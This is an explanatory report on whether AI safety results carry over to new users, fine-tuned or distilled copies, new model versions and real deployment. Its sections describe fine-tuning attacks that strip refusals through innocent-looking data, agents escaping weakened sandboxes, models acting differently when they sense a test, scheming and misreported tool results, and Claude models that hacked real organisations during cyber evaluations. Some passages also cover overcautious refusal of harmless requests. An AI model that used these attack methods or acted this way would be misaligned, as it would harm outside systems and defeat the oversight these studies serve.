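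GPT-5.5 suggested support in 71% of the conversations with spread-out signs, but the support workers usually wanted something firmer. The researchers scored only the last reply, so a model got no credit for urging the user to see a doctor five messages earlier. They also tested the models without the system prompts, memory and safety classifiers that companies add to their products. ChatGPT might do better with these, although OpenAI's notes focus on suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and most of the signs in this study are less severe.

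The results resemble cases where surrounding text hides a harmful request from a guardrail. For most of these models, the safeguard depends partly on the user describing the problem all at once. Tests that state the problem in a single message always meet this condition.

### Recognising distress without acting on it

A user's delusions can also stop a model from responding properly to their distress. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated pairs of conversations in which the user became increasingly distressed and finally talked about self-harm or hurting others. In one conversation of each pair, the user also had a delusion, such as believing that the chatbot was conscious or that they had a divine mission.

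In the final stage, the small open model OLMo-3-7B directed users to help in 37.2% of its replies when there was no delusion and in 8.3% when there was one. When asked to rate the user's distress, however, the models nearly always identified it, with or without a delusion. The failure apparently came between identifying the distress and acting on it, much as the nutrition lessons in Bangladesh taught mothers more without improving what their children ate. But the models rated the distress only when asked, so they may not have taken it into account otherwise.

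The researchers also had the four open models check for delusional beliefs and write themselves advice on how to respond before replying. This made the models less likely to confirm a delusion. But it depends on the model detecting the delusion, and OLMo missed 80% of the delusional messages. Another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrongly detected delusions in 62% of messages from users who had none. Some of the models that most need the fix therefore lack a support factor for it, the ability to detect delusions reliably.

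GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did well throughout, and directed deluded users to help more often than the other models did. In the other study, however, GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard only 3% of the time. The most likely reason for the difference is that Aquilina and colleagues' simulated users eventually said something alarming, while Peart and colleagues' users never did. Reading only one of these studies would give the wrong idea of how GPT-5.5 responds to people in distress.

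### When the same answer is safe for one person and not another

In all these studies, the model responds differently when people write differently. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) instead kept the answer the same and changed the person receiving it. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and money. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for particular users whose profiles came from people with experience in healthcare or financial advice.

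The same answers scored about 5 for a generic user, 5 to 6 for users with few vulnerabilities, and about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users. Advice to pay off the highest-interest debt first, for example, is sensible for someone with a steady income but could be disastrous for someone about to be evicted over unpaid rent.

The researchers tested whether the gap would close if users explained their circumstances. They added up to five personal details to each question, using either the details that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention or those that the professionals considered most important for safe advice. Neither set closed the gap completely.

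The size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers call the study exploratory and didn't check the judge's scores against those of human experts. A judge may also mark down almost any answer once it reads that the user is ill, poor and alone. But even if the exact scores are wrong, a developer can't find out whether advice is safe for vulnerable people by scoring it for an average person.

### Support factors and standards of harm

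A safety result may not hold for a different group of users, either because they lack something the mitigation needs or because an output that was harmless to the people in the test is harmful to the new users.

A warning prevents harm only if the user reads it, believes it and can act on it. ChatGPT refers people in the United States to the 988 crisis line and people in Britain to Samaritans, but a referral is little use to someone who can't reach the service. Even a correct referral may lead to a queue. Peart and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.7 million people in England were waiting for mental health care in 2025, and a survey in which 42% of people said they had got worse while they waited. Progresa's founder foresaw this problem for places without clinics, and no change to the model would solve it.

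Copyright is an example of the second. One prompt in the institutes' test, about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, was meant to check whether models would help someone infringe copyright. The people who assessed the Cantonese answers applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016. Helping with the same request would have been a failure in some countries but acceptable in Canada.

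A user's expertise can affect both how harmful an answer is and whether a partial refusal works. The same answer can do less harm when given to an authorised security professional than to a criminal. If a model gives a warning and half of the instructions, a beginner may be stuck, while an expert may be able to supply the other half.

Users' ages can also affect whether a mitigation works in a new deployment. OpenAI used to define a single ideal behaviour for all users, and later added protections for those it knows are under 18. Some content is acceptable for adults but harmful for children, so the standard for the system's behaviour depends on age. The protections also depend on the system knowing the user's age. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer on how chatbots should respond to people at risk, points out that underage users can often misstate it. A test in which every simulated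 child gives the right age would measure how well the protections work once they are switched on, but not how often real children would get them.

To check for a missing support factor, an operator can keep the standard fixed and test whether the mitigation still works for the new users, for example by spreading a complaint over ten messages or asking whether people understood the warning. To check whether the standard has changed, the operator can ask people who know the new users to rejudge answers that passed the original test. If they reject some of those answers, reweighting the old results by group won't help, because the original test counted those answers as safe.

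## Moving a mitigation to another model

So far the refund agent's tools, inputs and customers have changed while its model has stayed the same, but eventually the model will change too. The company might fine-tune it (train it further) on the company's support conversations. The developer might replace it with a new version. Or the company might switch to an unrelated model and try to make it safe with a training method that worked on another model.

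Portcullis reads text, so the company can put the same filter in front of any of these models. Refusals are harder to move, because they come from the model's training.

### Fine-tuned copies

Fine-tuning adjusts a model so that the answers in some new training data become more probable. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives the standard formula for what *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) calls benign fine-tuning, where the data contain no harmful content and no refusals:

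*Loss = −(average of log π(y | x) over the training data)*

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the answer to it in the training data, and *π(y | x)* is the probability that the model gives that answer. Training lowers the loss by raising these probabilities. The formula has no term for harmful requests, so a change that makes the model better at answering support questions lowers the loss even if it also makes the model less likely to refuse an attack.

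Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety, as *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) recounts. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B both became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, though the loss was smaller than with harmful training data.

The choice of harmless training examples also affects safety. He et al. (2024) picked out harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal calculations, and found that training on them reduced safety. *Safety Offset Learning* wrote harmless requests that a model wrongly refused, paired them with harmless answers, and studied when training on these pairs made the model answer harmful requests as well. A support team's records could easily contain such examples. If the model refuses to discuss stolen cards,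 and staff help customers with them every day, training on the staff's answers would correct that fault but might also weaken refusals that the company wants to keep.

People can also remove refusals on purpose with training examples that look innocent, so reading through the data isn't a complete safeguard. *Safety Offset Learning* describes one attack that encodes harmful requests and answers, and another that pairs harmless requests with answers that first refuse and then comply. The second attack gets past defences that protect only the first few words of an answer.

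### What fine-tuning leaves in place

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning made some of them refuse less, but not all. In all 138, the researchers could still tell from the model's activations whether a request was harmful.

When refusals weaken, the model can probably still recognise harm. *When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that leads from a harmful request to a refusal, which would also explain why developers can recover the lost safety. Rodríguez and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising harm and refusing when they gave models tools, so fine-tuning and adding tools seem to affect the same step, though they are quite different changes.

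For an operator, this suggests that a probe might still work on a copy whose refusals have failed. But fine-tuning can shift the activations, so the original probe may need retraining or a new threshold even when the information it needs is still there.

Developers can also try to protect refusals during fine-tuning. The method in *RefusalGuard* preserves the internal structure behind refusals while the model learns its new task. In fine-tuning on the maths problems, it kept much more of the models' safety than ordinary fine-tuning did, and the models remained competitive at maths. A company that needs to fine-tune its refund agent can therefore reduce the risk, but would still have to test the result.

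### Compressed and distilled copies

Companies also make smaller versions of models to save money. They can compress a model, often by storing the same parameters less precisely, or distill it by training a smaller model to imitate its answers.

A compressed copy starts from nearly the same parameters as the original, so most of its answers should stay the same. The answers most likely to change are those where the original was close to responding differently. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model refuses whenever an internal score is above 0, and that compression moves each score up or down by as much as 0.2. The copy will still refuse a request that scored 3, but might comply with one that scored 0.1. If only 2% of test requests score within 0.2 of the threshold, the refusal rate can fall by at most 2 percentage points. But an attacker who keeps rewording a request until the model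 complies is searching for those cases. A small change in the refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts could therefore understate how much easier the copy is to attack.

A distilled copy has different parameters and learns to refuse only if its training teaches it to. If a company distils a large model using ordinary support conversations, the large model will rarely have had reason to refuse, so the small one will see few refusals. The large model's test results are then very weak evidence about the small one, even though the two may answer everyday questions in almost the same words.

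### The developer's next version

When a developer releases a new version of a model, results for the old version can be badly out of date, and the customer may not know what changed in training. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported on tests of three Anthropic models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep an agent away from other systems. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

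The rate for Mythos 5 was more than twelve times that for Mythos 5.2, while Opus 5.5, from another Anthropic product line, had almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2. Names are a poor guide to which models behave alike. In this case the newer version was safer, so a developer who relied on the older result would have been too pessimistic. But developers can't count on that, and an equally large change in the other direction would turn a rare problem into a common one.

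These figures come from one kind of test, in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, so they don't show how often the models would do this in ordinary use. Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which might account for some of the improvement.

A good result on one test also doesn't mean that a version is safer overall. Opus 5.5 rarely left the sandbox, but it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared in Anthropic's agent tests. The company with the refund agent would probably care more about the refusal result, since its attackers will mostly ask the agent for money.

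### One training recipe, seven models

When a developer publishes a successful safety method, other people may use it on models that the developer never tried. In a small pilot of this kind, Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models in exactly the same way, on 80 harmful requests with short written refusals and 80 harmless instructions with ordinary answers. The training data contained no tools.

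They then tested each model with the page-fetching tool from their other experiments, on 296 different harmful requests and on harmless requests to summarise the same pages. Before the training, all seven models had fetched the page for nearly all the harmless requests.

| Model | Harmful requests with a tool call, before | After | Harmless requests with a tool call, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
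| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the first three models, harmful calls fell by 61.5, 54.8 and 19.6 percentage points, and harmless calls hardly changed. Llama-3.2-3B also made far fewer harmful calls, but it stopped fetching the page for about a fifth of the harmless requests.

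The recipe failed on the other three. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool, even for harmless requests. Qwen got stuck repeating the tokens that begin a tool call, so its 99% reflects a malfunction more than compliance with attackers' requests.

Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, with a single random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training). With 296 test requests, we can be fairly confident that this copy of Llama-3.1-8B makes fewer harmful calls than the original, but we can't tell how much the result would vary between training runs. Using the same settings for all seven models is also a little unfair to the method, since a developer would normally adjust them for each. The failures are much stronger evidence against reusing a recipe unchanged than against refusal training in general.

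The recipe reduced harmful calls almost three times as much in Hermes-3-8B as in Llama-3.1-8B, even though both come from the same Meta model. Hermes made more harmful calls than Llama before the recipe was applied and fewer afterward. A safety warning combined with a stricter tool description also worked better on Hermes, cutting harmful calls by 35.8 points, compared with 16.2 in Llama.

Another of the paper's experiments may help explain these differences. The researchers shifted each model's activations along the pattern associated with refusing in chat, and compared the effect with that of a random shift. Among the four models with usable results, the shift reduced tool calls by 71.4 points in Mistral-Nemo, 33.3 in Hermes and 5.8 in Llama-3.1-8B, and increased them by 11.9 in Qwen. The four models rank in the same order on the recipe's results.

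Four models are very few, and the effect sizes aren't strictly comparable because the researchers chose the strength of the shift separately for each model. But the pattern makes sense, because teaching a model to refuse in text should affect its tool calls only if whatever produces the written refusal also influences the calls. That influence would be a support factor for the recipe, and a developer could measure it before any training.

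A company that expects to change models often has a reason to prefer mitigations that don't depend on a model's internals. Nawal and colleagues compared two kinds of classifier for spotting harmful requests that would lead to a tool call. At a 5% false positive rate, classifiers that read the model's activations caught 98.7% to 100% of these requests, and classifiers that read only the text caught 98.4% to 99.4%. They trained both kinds separately for each model, on requests generated from templates, so real traffic would probably be harder to classify. When the two kinds perform about equally well, the text classifier is easier to keep after a model change, because a new model can have a different number of layers and entirely different activations.

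### Europe's "similarly safe or safer" rule

Regulators also have to decide when evidence about one model can count for another. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as helping people build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety chapter applies to about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement by the experts who led the drafting on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

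Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), relax some of the duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. Providers have to judge this separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. Paraphrased as premises, the conditions are:

1. The reference model was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, its risks were acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has the report.
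2. The provider knows enough about the reference model, including its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and mitigations.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.
4. The provider doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could lead to this kind of harm.
5. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, ignoring negligible differences and small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
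6. There is no known difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is materially higher.

If all six are true, the new model counts as similarly safe or safer. The provider then doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk or give them free access to the model after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can also skip the updated report that the AI Office otherwise expects every six months for the most capable models. The provider must still do its own assessment of the model, justify the comparison in its report and leave a margin for error. If the reference model loses that status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

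This argument resembles Cartwright and Hardie's, but it concerns whether a risk is acceptable rather than whether a mitigation works. The difference matters for models that are safe only because of their mitigations. Suppose a reference model could help someone build a weapon but reliably refuses to. A fine-tuned copy that has become slightly worse at everything, including refusing, would meet the benchmark condition even though it is more dangerous.

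Only the condition about differences between the models could rule out this copy, but it covers only *known* differences, and a provider that hasn't tested the copy's refusals doesn't know of any. The Code partly makes up for this elsewhere. The more a provider's judgement of the risk depends on its mitigations, the more thoroughly its own evaluations must test them, including against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. So the rule mainly removes the independent check on those tests, which matters if a provider is in a hurry or has tested its refusals only in chat.

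The conditions cover some support factors better than others:

| What might change | How the conditions deal with it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Benchmark scores must not be materially higher | Light-weight benchmarks may miss a new ability |
| Routes to harm | The provider must foresee no materially different scenario | Routes that nobody thought of |
| Refusals and other mitigations | No known difference that would increase the risk | Damage that nobody has looked for |
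| Tools | Differences in "affordances" count, in one version of the text | The other version omits the word |
| Languages and users | Nothing specific, though they could be "other reasonable grounds" | Whether the provider thinks to check them |

The two versions in the table are a PDF of the chapter and the Future of Life Institute's web page. The PDF lists architecture and affordances (which include access to tools) among the relevant differences, while the web page lists only capabilities, propensities and safety mitigations. Refusals can fall sharply once a model has tools, so a provider should treat new tools as a relevant difference under either version. It should treat new languages the same way, since Zhang and colleagues found that some model families were least safe in English and others in Swahili or Javanese.

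Accepting any model from before July 2025 as a reference, without a full assessment, is probably a small loophole by now. The new model can't be materially more capable than its reference, and models from early 2025 are far behind the leading models of late 2026.

Gradual change could be a bigger problem. If a provider compared each version only with the one before, and each carried 3% more risk than the last, the tenth successor would carry about 34% more risk than the original. The Code seems to prevent this, since a newer model must have completed the full assessment to serve as a reference.

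### When to test again

Developers also need rules about when an old result expires. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers some for a hypothetical developer to adapt. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, based the draft mainly on the Code. It suggests light tests at these points:

- each time effective compute doubles (roughly, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better methods)
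- after each stage of training that follows the initial one
- before giving the model new tools, or giving new teams access to it
- before using the model for important internal work
- when benchmarks reveal new capabilities

The Code lets providers choose when to run light tests, but it requires a full reassessment if they have reasonable grounds to think their case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Its examples of such grounds include further training, additional tools, new uses, a serious incident involving a similar model, and developments that undermine the external validity of earlier evaluations. A provider making a change deliberately must finish the reassessment before releasing the changed model.

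Compute alone would be a poor trigger for retesting mitigations. Nawal and colleagues trained models three times on 160 examples of at most 1,024 tokens each. That is less than half a million tokens, which is negligible next to the trillions developers use to train a model initially. Yet it more than halved harmful calls in some models and made two others stop using their tool. Testing after each stage of training, as METR suggests, would catch such changes if the tests included refusals and ordinary tool use. But METR's light tests are meant to establish which risk tier a model has reached, and the tiers depend on what the model is *able* to do, so a developer could follow the timetable and still miss a mitigation that has stopped working.

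There are good reasons not to repeat every evaluation. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A developer that spent that long on each of ten small revisions a year, one after another, would need 200 business days, most of a working year. Delays also reduce safety when a revision fixes a fault. If Mythos 5.2's improvement in the sandbox reflects how it behaves in use, keeping customers on Mythos 5 for another month would have been the riskier choice. Evaluators who spend less time confirming that minor updates are harmless also have more time for models with new abilities.

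The objection is that the provider decides which changes are minor. It usually wants to release the model, and it may expect in good faith that two versions will behave alike when they don't. The recipe pilot and the sandbox results both include closely related models that behaved very differently. Testing revealed these differences, which would not have been obvious from the models' names or origins.

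A compromise is to run a short test after every change and save the full evaluation for changes that look important or produce a surprising result. The short test has to measure the mitigation as well as the model's capabilities. It also has to include harmless requests, because otherwise a model like the retrained Granite would get a perfect score.

The Code also requires providers to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting a risk would no longer hold, and to reassess the model if one of those conditions occurs. This amounts to writing down the support factors, which would be useful for companies the Code doesn't cover too. For the refund agent, the company's list might include a new model version, any fine-tuning, a change of tools and a new language. Whoever installs an update could then check the list instead of working out again why the original test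 result was a reason for confidence.

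## Whether an evaluation predicts behaviour in deployment

Running a short test after each update is useful only if the test predicts what the updated agent will do in real use. That prediction is another transfer, with the test as the study setting and real use as the target. Even if the model is identical in both, three things have to be true:

1. The inputs in the test resemble the inputs in use, or testers know enough about the differences to adjust for them.
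2. The harness in the test behaves like the harness in use.
3. The model doesn't behave differently because somebody is testing it.

Many safety tests aren't designed to meet the first condition. Testers choose difficult prompts because these reveal faults quickly, but the attack success rate on such prompts is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter one. A test built from ordinary use should predict that rate better, and OpenAI has tried one on a large scale.

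### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with one model and had the next model continue them. The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
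3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another model grade every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast for that fault.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the rates with the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others covered dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

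The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business customers, OpenAI's coding agent and any conversation with an attached file, so the results apply mainly to ordinary consumer chat.

The team registered its forecasts and scoring rules for GPT-5.4 before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after release, but before any member had looked at the real rates. The team later found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods. Correcting them made the simulation look worse by comparison, and the paper gives the corrected results.

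### How good the forecasts were

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For example, GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 replies. Using the rates the paper lists for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that simply copy GPT-5.2's rates.

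Predicting whether a fault will become more or less common is harder. The researchers compared their simulation with OpenAI's usual hard prompts, real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of one type of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the hard prompts correctly predicted 7 (54%).

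Three of the six wrong predictions from the hard prompts concerned extremist content. Every model scored 0.0% unsafe on those prompts, so the test couldn't predict any change, but the real rate rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. The simulation is probably better at predicting direction, but 13 cases are too few to show how much better.

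The hardest baseline to beat was the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. The researchers had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than this baseline, but its overall score was no better (p = 0.66), although it was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less.

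Assuming no change is bound to work well when little changes. It can never warn anyone about a new problem, though, and developers don't know in advance which rates will change. These are some of the forecasts, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
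| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the kind of warning developers would want before a release. The last row, the study's worst failure, is calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast.

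Calculator hacking is also the only evidence that the audit can find new faults. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an audit of the simulated replies would have revealed it before release. They knew of no other significant new fault in ChatGPT during the period, so the audit has been tested on only one new fault, which was fairly common.

Some errors would not appear in these comparisons. The same model graded the simulated and the real replies, so if it missed half of the invented facts in both, the forecast would match the measured rate and both would be too low.

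### Where the errors came from

A forecast could be wrong because people's conversations had changed since the researchers collected them, or because the simulation didn't work like the real product. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. This splits the error into two parts:

*Forecast ÷ real rate = (simulated rate in old conversations ÷ simulated rate in new conversations) × (simulated rate in new conversations ÷ real rate)*

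All the rates are for GPT-5.4. The first bracket measures the effect of changing the conversations, because the model and the simulation are the same in both halves. The second measures the effect of the simulation, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same. If the changed conversations make a forecast a third too low (0.67) and the simulation cuts it in half (0.5), the forecast will be about a third of the real rate. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

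For the worst forecasts, most of the error came from the simulation. If it had matched the real product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on. They say they have since fixed this, but the paper doesn't include new forecasts to confirm it.

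Adjusting for the mix of conversations, as the transport formula does, would therefore not have corrected the calculator-hacking forecast. The harness was a larger problem than the mix, even though the researchers work at the company that built the product. Outside testers usually know much less about the harness.

Inputs may matter more in other deployments, because the study compared consecutive versions of one chat product, whose users probably asked for much the same things from one month to the next. A company that turns a chatbot into a refund agent changes the inputs far more. Williams and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence of robustness when a model gains substantially new abilities to act.

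For the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI updated the system prompt. A forecast can therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same.

Replaying conversations also doesn't reveal much about very rare faults. A disastrous fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, so developers still need red-teaming to look for such faults.

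### Replaying an agent's work

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots, because each step depends on files, websites and other systems that may have changed. Testers also can't safely let an unreleased agent act on the live systems, because it could cause the harm the test was meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a language model invent the results of the agent's tool calls. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent. To make the invented results realistic, they gave the simulating model:

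- the original session, so that the same call could get the same result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time
- a collection of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

Another model then saw a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing. The judge was based on GPT-5.4, so a stronger model might still detect a difference. But an imperfect simulation can still be useful for the refund agent, whose payment tool returns much simpler results than a large codebase does.

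### Forecasts from public conversations

Most outside testers can't get a company's private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made with recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

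*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat conversations to forecast how often five OpenAI models would misbehave in deployment, and found a correlation of 0.65 between the forecast and real rates. The forecasts were much worse for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. By one measure, the errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations used contained at most two user messages, so they included very little that resembles an agent's work.

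An outside tester could reasonably use old public chats to find out which ordinary faults are common in a new chatbot, but those chats would be nearly useless for predicting how often an agent will pay the wrong person.

### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

A model has evaluation awareness if it recognises, or can recognise, that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they showed complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test or real use. Second, they checked how often GPT-5.2, while doing the task, reasoned without prompting that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Third, they checked how often it engaged in what they call metagaming, which is reasoning about the process for overseeing its work.

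| Source | Identified as a test when asked | Unprompted reasoning about an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
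| Mathematics exam | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Across the ordinary tests, the copy identified 98.9% to 100% as tests. Simulated deployment was almost indistinguishable from real use because everything except the last reply was real use. This is a strong reason to prefer it.

The high figures for ordinary tests are less alarming than they look. The copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py", and recognising a test doesn't necessarily make its result inaccurate. Awareness is more worrying in a test for scheming, because a model that schemes could hide this by behaving well during the test.

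The second and third measures depend on the model writing down its reasoning, which may become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that these tests indicate a weakening in several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. If a model writes down less of its thinking, a low rate of written reasoning about tests is weaker evidence that it hasn't noticed it is being tested.

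### Recognising a test and acting on it

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the evidence, argues that conclusions from evaluations aren't valid unless testers address models' awareness of being tested. This is right when awareness changes the behaviour that a test measures. Recognising a test changes that behaviour in some cases but not in others.

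In one case, awareness was common but had little visible effect. The research organisation Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on a test by letting it learn that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs of awareness in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. The model still answered almost every question correctly.

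In another case, models' awareness of being tested did affect their behaviour. After OpenAI and Apollo trained models not to scheme, the models took fewer covert actions in tests but reasoned more often about being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed that reasoning and less common when they introduced it. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, conclude that at least part of the improvement depended on the models' awareness of the test. The improvement might therefore be smaller in real use if the clues that prompt such reasoning are absent.

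They define a quantity that separates acting on a test from recognising it:

*Evaluation differential = rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions − rate in conditions like real use*

Suppose a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer accepts anything up to 10%. If the differential (the test rate minus the rate in real use) is −20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 5% − (−20%) = 25%. The model passes the test but is well over the limit in use. If the differential is zero, the two rates are equal, so it doesn't matter for this purpose whether the model knew about the test.

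Averaging more test results can't reveal whether a model behaves differently in tests than in realistic conditions. One model might always behave safely in tests and never in realistic conditions, while another behaves safely half the time in both. Both would score 50% on an equal mix of the two conditions. Testers have to score the conditions separately to tell the models apart.

If a model behaves differently in tests than in deployment, some conclusions from the tests are less reliable than others. A model that helped with an attack in a test is still capable of doing so. A claim about how often it will help in real use is much weaker, and a claim that the rate is below some limit may be false.

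Developers don't always publish what people need to estimate the differential between a model's behaviour in evaluation and in deployment. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum user cheema (2026) discusses an audit of Mythos 5.2 in which Anthropic used tools for reading the model's internal activity. The judge connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of the audit's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made. Without that, a reader can't tell whether to raise or lower the audit's estimate of the risk.

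A model that infers it may be in a test does not necessarily behave better, because it may also infer that its actions have no real consequences.

### The tests that reached the real internet

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Each model had to break into a machine in a fictional company to find a piece of secret information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests.

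Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks so that it could measure what the models could do without them. Doing this is safe only if the test environment is sealed. The seal was a support factor, a condition the test depended on, but people took it for granted. Neither company noticed that the seal was missing until Anthropic reviewed its records months after the first incidents.

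In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository most people use to install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. It had reasoned repeatedly that it was in a simulation. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the secret it was looking for on its intended target, so it attacked a real company with almost the same name.

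Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to a failure of the harness and its operation than a failure of alignment, because the models had been given false information. In September, after further experiments, it concluded instead that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless about possible harm.

The experiments replayed parts of the original runs with one thing changed. For Opus 4.7, they produced these results:

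| Change to the run | How often the model engaged with the real company's systems |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Added a record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Added a notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
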